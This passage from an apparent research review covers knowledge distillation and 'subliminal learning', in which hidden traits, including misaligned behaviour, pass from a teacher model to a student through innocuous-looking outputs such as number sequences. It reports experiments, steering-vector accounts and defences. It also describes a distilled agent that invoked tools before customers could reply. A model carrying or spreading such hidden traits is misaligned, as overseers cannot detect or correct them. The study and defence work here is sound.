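Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study with BERT and DistilBERT, which read text in both directions, and with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and its student Minitron, which has half as many layers. DistilBERT, like DistilGPT2, had no head for detecting similar items. Disabling the head that detects numbers lowered BERT's logit difference by 7% but eliminated DistilBERT's. In the last layer, however, disabling the MLP lowered BERT's logit difference by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%. Eight of Minitron's components each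 lowered its performance by at least 20% when disabled, compared with two of Llama's.

Disabling a single component lowered performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student, DistilGPT2. The averages for teacher and student were 6.3% and 16.9% in the BERT pair, and 0.8% and 2.2% in the Llama pair. Some increase would be expected because the students have half as many layers, and the average would double if the same total effect were spread over half as many components. But it rose by a factor of 4.0 in the GPT-2 pair, about 2.7 in the BERT pair and about 2.6 in the Llama pair, so the students seem to have lost some of their teachers' backup mechanisms. The comparison included no small model trained without a teacher, so the loss could come from the students' size rather than from distillation.

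*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares distilled students with students trained without distillation. It measures interactions, the joint effects of groups of input words on a model's prediction. The distilled students relied on fewer strong interactions and shared more of them with the teacher. Imitating a teacher's outputs can therefore make a student respond to more of the same groups of words, though the two models could do so through different circuits.

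To compare whole models, Haskins and Adams devised an alignment score. They matched each of the teacher's components to the most similar one in the student, and the score was high if matched components had similar activations and similar importance for the task. The Llama pair scored 0.98 on the number task, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77. The BERT pair had closer logit differences than the GPT-2 pair despite its lower alignment, so similar performance was a poor guide to similar internals.

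However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. GPT-2 and its student, DistilGPT2, scored 0.94 on the series of number words, although DistilGPT2 failed the task. Matched components that are unimportant in both models count as agreeing in importance, which may be why the score stays high when a few essential components fail.

### Did the student inherit circuits or copied layers?

The numbers of the matched heads suggest that much of DistilGPT2's similarity to its teacher came from its starting weights. Counting from zero, head 4 in the teacher's layer 4 matches head 4 in the student's layer 2, head 11 in the teacher's layer 7 matches head 11 in the student's layer 3, and head 1 in the teacher's layer 9 matches head 1 in the student's layer 4. In unrelated networks, head numbers would match only by chance, and with 12 heads per layer, all three would match about once in 1,700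 cases. In the task with names, a head that attends to the previous word also has the same number in both models, and its attention patterns are almost identical.

The most likely explanation is that DistilGPT2 began with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, which would make it a same-start student. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation dropped the head for similar items because few tasks need it. But that head is in the teacher's layer 1, and the MLP that favoured repetition is in layer 8. If DistilGPT2 didn't start with copies of those layers, it lacked both components before distillation began.

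Minitron is a documented case of a student copying its teacher's internals. Its developers removed 16 of Llama's 32 layers and then distilled the teacher into what remained, using 94 billion tokens. They chose which layers to keep by the shortened model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Choosing by output therefore clearly decided which internals the later model inherited. The candidates were different sets of layers from one network, and the student inherited all the attention heads and MLPs in the chosen set, including those that had nothing to do with WinoGrande.

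### Training a student to copy the mechanism

Developers who know which circuit they want to pass on can include it in the student's training loss. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In one task, the models read where several objects were and then had to name the object in a particular box. Earlier research had identified the teacher's circuit for this task.

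Wadhwa and colleagues first had to match the student's heads to the teacher's. They disabled each head in both models, measured the model's accuracy and subtracted it from the student's original accuracy. They then paired heads with similar results. Because they subtracted from the same number for both models, the paired heads are those whose removal leaves the teacher and the student with nearly equal accuracy. This is a crude way to match functions, since heads that do different jobs can be equally important.

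They then trained the student with the loss

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA),

where L_task rewards giving the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the paired heads, CKA is the similarity measure described earlier, and λ sets how much the heads' similarity counts.

The 3-billion-parameter student started at 72% accuracy and reached 78% when all its weights were trained on the teacher's answers. With the heads aligned, it reached 82%, close to the teacher's 85%, even though only the weights of the circuit's heads changed. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%. Aligning whole layers gave 79%. In a second task, about what characters in a story believe, alignment raised the student's accuracy to 65%, compared with 63% from training all its weights on answers alone.

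They also checked the 1-billion-parameter student for the mechanism itself. Training on answers alone raised the average CKA between paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.41, while training with the combined loss raised it to 0.71. The larger increase is unsurprising because the combined loss directly rewarded higher CKA, so two other measurements are better evidence. In the heads that fetch the answer, the share of attention on the correct object was 37% before training, 44% after training on answers alone and 56% after training with the combined loss. The rank correlation between the importance of each student head and that of its partner in the teacher rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with the combined loss.

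The method works only if researchers already know the teacher's circuit and the student already has a weak version of the ability. *OPMD* (2026) takes a broader approach that doesn't target a particular circuit. It feeds the teacher's intermediate activations through a frozen copy of the student, and trains the student to reproduce the effect those activations have on its later computation. Ordinary distillation doesn't train for this, so how closely a student's mechanism follows the teacher's depends on the student's starting weights and on which solution gradient descent happens to find.

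### A habit that the teacher didn't have

Distillation can also give students traits that neither they nor their teachers had shown. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools. Their student was a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used reinforcement learning to train each teacher on a different kind of task, starting from either that same model or a 30-billion-parameter relative.

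During distillation, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher scored each token by

A = log q(v) − log p(v).

Training made a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The loss covered only situations that came up in the training tasks, so the student could apply what it learned to other tasks in ways the teacher did not.

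In one experiment, Kong and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to solve mathematics problems without tools. They tested the student before and after distillation on problems for which it could run Python code. Before distillation, the student tried to use the tool in 70.4% of attempts and solved 16.7% of the problems. Afterwards, it tried in only 14.4% and solved 38.0%. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown that the student had improved, but not that it now mostly worked out its answers in words instead of running code.

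A teacher trained on simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a table, had a much worse effect on the student's customer service. The student began asking customers for information and calling a tool in the same message, before they could reply. In one case it asked for a user ID and immediately looked up an example ID from the tool's instructions. The last column of the table shows what share of the student's messages requesting information also included a tool call.

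| Teachers | Household tasks solved | Service tasks solved | Requests with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 41.5% | 0.04% |
| Household | 85.5% | 6.6% | 94.3% |
| Household and service | 83.4% | 68.9% | 0.24% |

The household teacher did this in only 0.67% of its requests to customers. Household tasks give the student nobody to ask, so they may have taught it to get information by acting, and it may then have applied this habit to customers. A team that chose between the two distilled students by household score would have kept the one that could hardly serve customers.

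Kong and colleagues could partly prevent the habit without any service data. They compared the teacher before and after its reinforcement learning, and left out of the student's training the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen the most. These included 19% of the points where the student began a tool call. After 20 updates, the student solved 29.9% of service tasks, compared with 11.5% when it trained on every token. Leaving out a random 5% did not give the same protection. All these measurements are of behaviour, so it is unknown whether the habit came from new circuits or from a change in when the student used old ones.

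### Start and capacity

In the earlier calculation for ten checkpoints, each generation kept half of the winner's advantage in an unmeasured trait. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this fraction differs between lines of models. For a latent capability, it could be close to one if the next model starts from the winner's weights, and close to zero if the next model starts from random weights and the winner's outputs show almost no sign of the capability. A line that alternates between these two kinds of start would carry hidden traits until the next start from random weights, then lose most of them.

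A student that shares its teacher's starting point can also carry traits that the teacher lacks. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student kept a latent ability in Korean after learning from an English-only teacher. If a team selects a teacher for its good behaviour and distils it into an older model, the older model's suppressed abilities may matter more than the teacher's.

A student's size also limits what it can inherit. With half the layers, it can't keep every component in its old place, so some have to disappear or have their functions partly taken over by others. But the students in these studies were smaller than their teachers, and at least one of them, probably more, was also built from its teacher's own layers. Nobody has yet separated the effects of size from those of the starting weights. Researchers could do so by distilling GPT-2 into students with 6 and 12 layers, starting some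 from copied layers and others from random weights, and looking for the same circuits in all of them.

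## Can a trait nobody chose pass to the next model through its outputs?

Suppose a team picks the best of ten checkpoints and wants to train the next model on its outputs. If the winner has an odd trait that the test didn't measure, the next model can acquire it even from outputs that have no visible connection with the trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Removing every output that shows the trait may therefore not stop it from being passed on.

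### Owls, cats and number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a language model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, and that copy came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an instruction that began "You love cats." It wrote number sequences, which another AI model checked for anything that might hint at cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives. The student was the same Qwen model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, the student answered "cat" 2.0% of the time before training on the numbers and 67.7%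 afterwards.

They also trained four Qwen models of other sizes on the same numbers. The rate at which these models answered "cat" rose by at most 0.7 percentage points, and in one case fell by 3.7. Cloud and colleagues had also found that the effect required teacher and student to share a base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an apparent exception, because they passed preferences to each other. According to a summary on the research blog of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, this was probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

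### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student's loss is half the square of that difference, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes its weights by

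Δθ = ηJᵀJδ.

The product of this step with δ is positive if the step takes the student towards the teacher:

δ · Δθ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. The derivation doesn't depend on what the text is about, so the result holds for numbers as well as for sentences about owls. If the teacher got its trait by gradient descent on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too.

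A student with different starting weights has a different table of slopes, J′. The trait's effect on the teacher's outputs then contributes ηJ′ᵀJδ to the student's step. Multiplying this by δ no longer gives a square, and can give a positive or negative result.

The derivation also shows that if δ has no effect on the teacher's outputs for the training text, Jδ is zero and the student learns nothing about δ. An internal difference can pass to the student only if it changes the output probabilities on that text, but the change need not be noticeable to a reader.

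### Small pushes over many steps

The theorem covers only one small step from θ₀, but distillation takes many, and after the first one the student is no longer at θ₀. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the push towards the trait continues after that step. They used a small image classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits with the first ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher had, and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student read digits with an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give 10%.

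At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient the student was following and the gradient that would have improved its reading of digits. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees.

To find out whether so slight an overlap mattered, they removed it. Whenever g pointed partly along t, they replaced it with

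g′ = g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t.

Accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. The overlap therefore caused the student to learn digits, at least in this small network.

There is similar evidence from language models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each number sequence r, written in response to a prompt p, by

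G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p).

A sequence has a high G if the model is more likely to write it when told to love owls than without that instruction. For sequences that the biased teacher wrote, the average G is a divergence, D, of the kind used in distillation losses. The average is therefore positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output probabilities, although a single sequence can have a negative G.

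The G of a single sequence only weakly predicted how training on it would move the student along the trait's direction, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the sequences into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average G and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase occurs because averaging reduces noise, but it also fits the digit experiment, in which many tiny effects added up to a large change.

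### A direction that carries the trait

Blank and colleagues looked for the trait inside the models. They suspected that the cat instruction acted like a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that shifts the model's behaviour when researchers add it.

They measured activations in the residual stream at the point where the model's answer begins. With h for these activations and x for a number prompt, they computed

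v_teacher = average of [h_original(cat instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)],

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)].

The first vector, v_teacher, is the change that the instruction makes in the original model, and the second is the change that training on the numbers made in the student. The two became closely aligned over the first 1,000 training steps. When a student trained on numbers written under a neutral instruction, the cosine between its vector and v_teacher stayed at about 0.1.

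Two vectors can point the same way without either causing the preference, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers under the cat instruction, students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference for cats. They then added v_teacher to the original model without the instruction, and students trained on its numbers acquired the preference. Adding v_student to the original model also made it name cats more often. When they reset the trained student's activations along v_student to their original values, over half of its preference disappeared but some remained, and they accept that the vector isn't a complete explanation.

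The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added to the original Qwen model, the more its student preferred that animal (a rank correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and students did not acquire those preferences.

Blank and colleagues explain the role of the shared model in the same terms. Adding a vector has some meaningful effects, such as talk of cats, and others peculiar to that one model, such as a slightly higher probability for certain numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects. A student with the same internals can still reproduce the peculiar ones by acquiring the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In a different model, the corresponding vector would have different effects on numbers.

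### Random directions pass too

Instead of giving the teacher an instruction, Blank and colleagues added a vector to its activations and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Some vectors stood for a style, such as talking like a pirate. Others, whose results matter most here, had no known meaning. They were either random vectors or features picked at random from a tool that breaks activations down into parts.

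Students acquired the vector in every case. Within 1,000 training steps, the cosine between the change in a student's activations and its teacher's vector was above 0.5, for random vectors as well as meaningful ones. The students also became better at predicting the altered teacher's numbers. But only vectors with a strong meaning changed how students behaved on ordinary prompts. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which had little effect on the teacher's own style, passed to the students without visibly changing their style.

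An internal trait can therefore pass from one model to another through outputs without anyone choosing it, and without any behaviour that a test would be likely to measure. Blank and colleagues' students acquired the random vector from numbers, although they started without it. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student, by contrast, kept its hidden Korean because it started with Korean weights.

Blank and colleagues added the vectors strongly enough to change which numbers the teacher wrote, so the vectors' effect was still visible in the outputs. A vector is also much simpler than a circuit. It is an average shift in activations, and the experiment doesn't show that students copy the steps a teacher uses to add numbers or retrieve a name.

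### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenged the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. They mainly used a 160-million-parameter model from the Pythia family and variants of it with different initial weights or a different order of training data. They also used models with about a billion parameters from OLMo, another open family. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it generate number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of them. For each student, they trained a control in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference.

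Three public Pythia variants were supposed to have different initial weights from the main model, but Tang and colleagues found that the weights were identical to the main model's from the first saved training step. This made the variants unsuitable, so the team had to train two new ones.

They measured the probability that a student would complete a sentence such as "My favorite animal is the" with the teacher's animal. Many runs showed no effect, so for each pair of models and each animal, they counted a student only if its probability was higher than that of every control under any training settings. If the controls reached 1%, 2% and 4%, a student at 3% would not count, even if its own control was the one at 1%. The table shows gains only for the students that counted, each compared with its own control.

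| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
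| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer does occur between different models, because many more students beat every control than chance would explain. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the label "control" 20,000 times, no reassignment matched the observed count in any row. But the transfer is usually small. With different initial weights and data order, 81% of students didn't beat the controls. The median of 0.8 points is for only the other 19%, so the median over all runs would almost certainly be lower.

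The rule also makes it risky to compare rows. The results don't show that a preference passes more easily to a different architecture, even though the figure is 2.5 points between Pythia and OLMo and only 0.8 between unrelated Pythia models. The 2.5 points come from a smaller share of runs, which had to beat different controls. The tests across architectures also tested only a preference for dogs, while those within Pythia used four animals.

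Even a small departure from the teacher's history can weaken transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained the main Pythia model with the same initial weights and data order, but on different hardware. Tiny numerical differences build up over a long training run, and transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

These models are very small by current standards. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The OLMo students showed little of this damage.

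### What do the numbers contain?

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the transfer of the preference depended on the order of the numbers. They took sequences from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the biased teacher used each number. These sequences still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

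A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text can receive a much clearer signal. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary passages and then match the teacher's probabilities at every position. They excluded any continuation that mentioned animals. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When the researchers varied initial weights and training data in small Pythia models, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

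Much of this transfer was fairly visible. A teacher that preferred bears had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even when the text was about something else. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer dropped sharply. Almost no transfer remained between the two sizes of Pythia they tested this way.

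Developers now commonly distil this way. A team that filters the text but keeps the full probabilities may therefore remove only the most obvious signs of a trait. The student can still learn the trait from the signs that remain, even if its starting weights differ from the teacher's.

### Disagreements about the conditions

The dispute over shared starting weights is partly about how small an effect counts. Blank and colleagues trained an OLMo student on a Qwen teacher's numbers. The student named cats 1.5% of the time before training and 1.7% after. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar test with a million sequences from a Qwen teacher. A student from Meta's Llama family named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent after. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57–80%. Each setting had only one run, but smaller tests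 with two runs showed the same gap. Sharing starting weights seems to make transfer much stronger, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary.

Traits pass between models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about New York City, Catholicism or Stalin passed between model families through normal-looking text. Prose can have a slightly warm tone that any model could pick up, so this may be a weak version of ordinary learning rather than the effect Blank and colleagues describe.

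Studies also disagree about whether transfer requires an adaptive optimiser. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients, while plain gradient descent uses the same step size for all weights. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, even when they adjusted it to reach a similar training loss. They suggest that a few weights with very large gradients outweigh the small push towards the trait. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with plain gradient descent in Pythia, at least as strong as with an adaptive optimiser, after raising the learning rate several hundredfold. Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce another group's success with plain gradient descent, so whether it transfers the trait may depend on the model or on details of tuning.

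Most of these experiments used low-rank training, or LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights W and training two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA, and the rank is the number of columns in B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and concluded that LoRA itself produces the effect. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all the weights, though some copying of steering vectors still occurred.

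*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this, reporting transfer at every rank and when all weights are trained, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues' results partly support that finding. When they trained all of Pythia's weights, they found no transfer with an adaptive optimiser at any of eight learning rates, but some with plain gradient descent. Low-rank training now seems unlikely to be strictly necessary for transfer, but it may still make transfer much easier. If so, developers who train all the weights on modest amounts of data would see less transfer.

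Failing to find the trait in a student model is also weak evidence that it didn't pass. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect often disappeared when the test context differed from the training context, so a student could show a preference under one set of instructions but not another.

### A trait that comes with the winner

When a team trains the next model on the winner's outputs, subliminal learning affects how much of the winner's unmeasured traits the next model keeps, but it doesn't make the winner more likely to have any particular trait. In the calculation for ten checkpoints, it would raise the fraction of the winner's difference that the next generation keeps, which would increase both correlated responses and drift. The increase should be greatest when the student starts from the same base model as the winner, and small when it starts from unrelated weights.

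The theorem gives less assurance about an accidental trait than it might seem to. Suppose the winner differs from its base model by δ = s + u, where s is what helped it win and u is something that came along with it. The student's first step moves it along u by

u · Δθ = η[‖Ju‖² + (Ju) · (Js)].

The first term is positive if u affects the outputs on the training text. The second can be negative if u and s push those outputs in opposite directions, and it can be larger in magnitude than the first. The student as a whole still moves towards the winner, but it won't necessarily acquire every trait the winner has.

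Most of the teachers in these experiments also had unusually strong traits, because researchers had put them there. The closest case to a real checkpoint is a teacher whose preference is in its weights rather than in an instruction. Blank and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Qwen on 400 questions and answers about cats. Its student preferred cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data, compared with 67.7% for the instructed teacher. An accidental trait could be weaker still. No researchers in these studies chose a teacher by its test score and then checked which other traits had passed to its student.

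Useful abilities can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student that started from the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the fine-tuning, stayed at 26.6% accuracy. If a team selects a model that is better at something the team didn't test, a student trained on that model's outputs may improve at it as well.

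Testing the chosen model's behaviour won't reliably predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught small Pythia teachers to prefer bears by training them on documents that mentioned how popular bears are. Teachers developed about as strong a preference when the documents made this point at the start as when they made it at the end, but passed on much less of it. First-person statements produced a stronger preference in the teachers than third-person ones, but less transfer.

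The choice of checkpoint also affects how much of a trait passes to the next model. Tang and colleagues took teachers and students from different points in Pythia's pretraining and trained them in every combination. Teachers learned the preference almost perfectly even at early checkpoints, but they passed on little of it through their numbers until later in pretraining, when transfer rose sharply. Some checkpoints were better teachers than students. One value for the teacher's checkpoint multiplied by one for the student's, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Choosing a later checkpoint because it scores higher could therefore increase how much of its unmeasured traits it passes on.

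The trait may change as it passes to the next model. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's preference affects a student's other preferences, and found clusters of related traits. Students sometimes came to prefer something similar, but not identical, to what the teacher preferred. The shifts were broad early in training and became more specific later. A team that checked a student only for the chosen model's exact trait could miss a related one.

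### Can developers stop it?

If a team knows which trait it wants to block, it can watch for that trait during training. Liu and colleagues measured how far the student model had moved in the trait's direction and added a penalty whenever that distance left a narrow range. When the teacher was misaligned, this reduced the share of misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

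Liminal training doesn't require knowing the trait. It penalises any departure from the original model's output probabilities, with a penalty that stays at full strength during the first pass through the data and then gradually falls to zero. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested it on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. When students trained on a biased teacher's worked solutions to mathematics problems, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.9 with liminal training. Average accuracy on the problems rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, although one Llama model gained 7.3 points less with liminal training.

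In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, however, liminal training lowered accuracy on digits, the trait it was meant to block, only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the student at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the animal's probability over all of training, so a delay alone would also have lowered their figure. But in the example they plot, the probability stayed close to that of an unbiased control.

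The harder problem is a trait that nobody suspects, as an accidental trait of a winning checkpoint would usually be. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to search for one. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the team fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher's trait affects everything it writes, it should change every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary from task to task. With Δ̄ for the average change in the weights and S for the table of variances and covariances across copies, the estimated direction of the trait is

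û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose the copies move an average of 1 along the trait's direction, with a variance of 0.02, and an average of 5 along a skill's direction, with a variance of 6. If the two are uncorrelated, dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait's direction even though the skill changed the weights more. The team can then amplify the estimated direction, see what the model starts to talk about, and remove it if it is unwanted. Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences without a list of animals to look for, and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks.

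The method returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a trait, and Egan and colleagues leave it to people to judge what the direction means. Someone who exaggerated an animal preference would see the animal turn up in unrelated answers, but exaggerating a copied random vector might produce nothing anyone could recognise.

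## What happens over several rounds of selection and retraining?

Subliminal learning can carry an accidental trait from a chosen checkpoint to the next model. Developers choose and retrain many times, so the trait could build up, fade or settle at some level. The outcome depends on how much of the trait each generation keeps, whether selection favours it in every round, and which weights each new model starts from.

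### Chains of learners

Researchers who study how languages change use a model called iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish showed in 2007 that if every learner starts with the same expectations and updates them by Bayes' rule, the languages they learn come to reflect those expectations, whatever the first learner knew.

Suppose a network can learn either of two methods, A and B. Before it sees any data it has an 80% chance of learning A and a 20% chance of learning B, which statisticians call its prior. Each model writes one output for the next model to learn from, either x or y. A model that uses A writes x 75% of the time, and a model that uses B writes x 25% of the time. After seeing x, the next model learns A with probability

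P(A | x) = (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.92.

After y, the next model uses A with probability 0.57. If a team picks a first model that uses B, the second model uses A with probability 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.57 = 0.66. This probability is 0.78 for the third model and 0.80 for the fourth, so the team's choice has almost no effect after three rounds of retraining.

The chain settles at the prior because the prior reproduces itself. With h for one model's method, d for its output and h′ for the next model's method,

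Σ P(h) P(d | h) P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′),

where the first sum runs over h and d and the second over d.

This assumes that each learner picks a method at random, in proportion to its probability. A learner that always takes the more probable method would choose A after either output, so an 80% inclination toward A would become a certainty. Ren and colleagues applied iterated learning to language models in 2024 to explain how slight biases can grow as models learn from each other's outputs. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the theory is only a rough guide to what real models do.

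A method disappears even faster if it can't be detected from the outputs. If A and B both wrote x equally often, the output would carry no information about the method, and the second model would return immediately to 80% and 20%. Lee and colleagues' fresh-start students came close to this, learning very little of their teacher's hidden Korean. In a chain of fresh-start students, the architecture and training recipe largely determine any mechanism that can't be inferred from the outputs.

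*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment built on this idea. In each of ten generations, a model with 7 billion parameters writes 50,000 continuations of short texts. The researchers filter these and fine-tune a new copy of the original base model on the ones they keep. Every new model therefore starts with the same prior, and changes can pass between generations only through the text. When developers instead continue training the previous generation's model, changes can also accumulate in the weights.

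### Retraining on the outputs people keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer, A, B and C, equally often. People keep 90% of the A answers, 60% of the B answers and 30% of the C answers, and the next model learns to reproduce the kept answers in exactly their proportions. With p for an answer's probability, k for the chance that people keep it and k̄ for the average chance over all answers, the next probability is

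p′ = p × k / k̄.

The table also gives the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures the variety of the answers in bits.

| Retraining rounds | A | B | C | Answers people keep | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 70% | 1.46 |
| 2 | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 77% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 22.2% | 2.8% | 82% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 82.7% | 16.3% | 1.0% | 84% | 0.72 |
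| 5 | 88.0% | 11.6% | 0.4% | 86% | 0.55 |

The share of answers that people keep rises in every round, and the Price equation gives the size of the rise. An answer's relative fitness is k/k̄, so the average of k increases by the covariance of k with k/k̄, which is Var(k)/k̄. A variance can't be negative, so the average can't fall. Ferbach and colleagues similarly proved in 2024 that expected reward rises when developers retrain generative models on curated outputs. The gains shrink because selection reduces the variation it depends on. In this example, the first round adds 10 percentage points and the fifth adds about 2.

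If a circuit contributes only to C answers, it is used in a third of the training examples at first and in about one in 280 after five rounds. A model that continues from its parent's weights could still have the circuit, unused, just as Lee and colleagues' bilingual student retained its Korean. Training would do little to form the circuit in a student that starts fresh, though approval would rise in both cases.

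Mixing in original data keeps some variety. If a fifth of each training set comes from the first model's answers, C levels off at about 10% instead of disappearing. Unlike people with graded preferences, a checker that keeps every correct answer and rejects every wrong one eliminates the wrong answers after one round but leaves the correct ones in the same proportions to each other. Two circuits that both give correct answers would then have no advantage over one another.

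### How model collapse differs

Variety can also disappear without selection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models trained on more and more machine-made data. Rare outputs disappear first. If a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the answer won't appear in a sample of 100. A model trained only on that sample would then never give the missing answer, and neither would its successors.

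In the simplest case, each model learns only from the previous model's outputs. According to Xie and Hu, the models eventually produce only one output, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. This process is called drift, and it doesn't favour good answers over bad ones. Curation, by contrast, pushes towards A every time in the three-answer example.

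Curation can reduce variety much faster than random sampling alone. With three equally likely answers, two answers picked at random differ 67% of the time. If each generation learned from 100 unfiltered answers, this figure would fall to an average of about 63% after five rounds. In the curated example, it falls to 21%.

Sampling settings can also reduce variety. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. If one output is twice as probable as another, and each generation of the model trains on samples the previous one produced at a temperature of 0.8, the first output will be about eight times as probable as the second after five rounds.

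Xie and Hu treat model collapse as a loss of quality and report that enough real data in each round can keep models stable. A series of models trained on curated data is harder to judge, because it can lose rare outputs while its test scores improve.

### Five generations of planners

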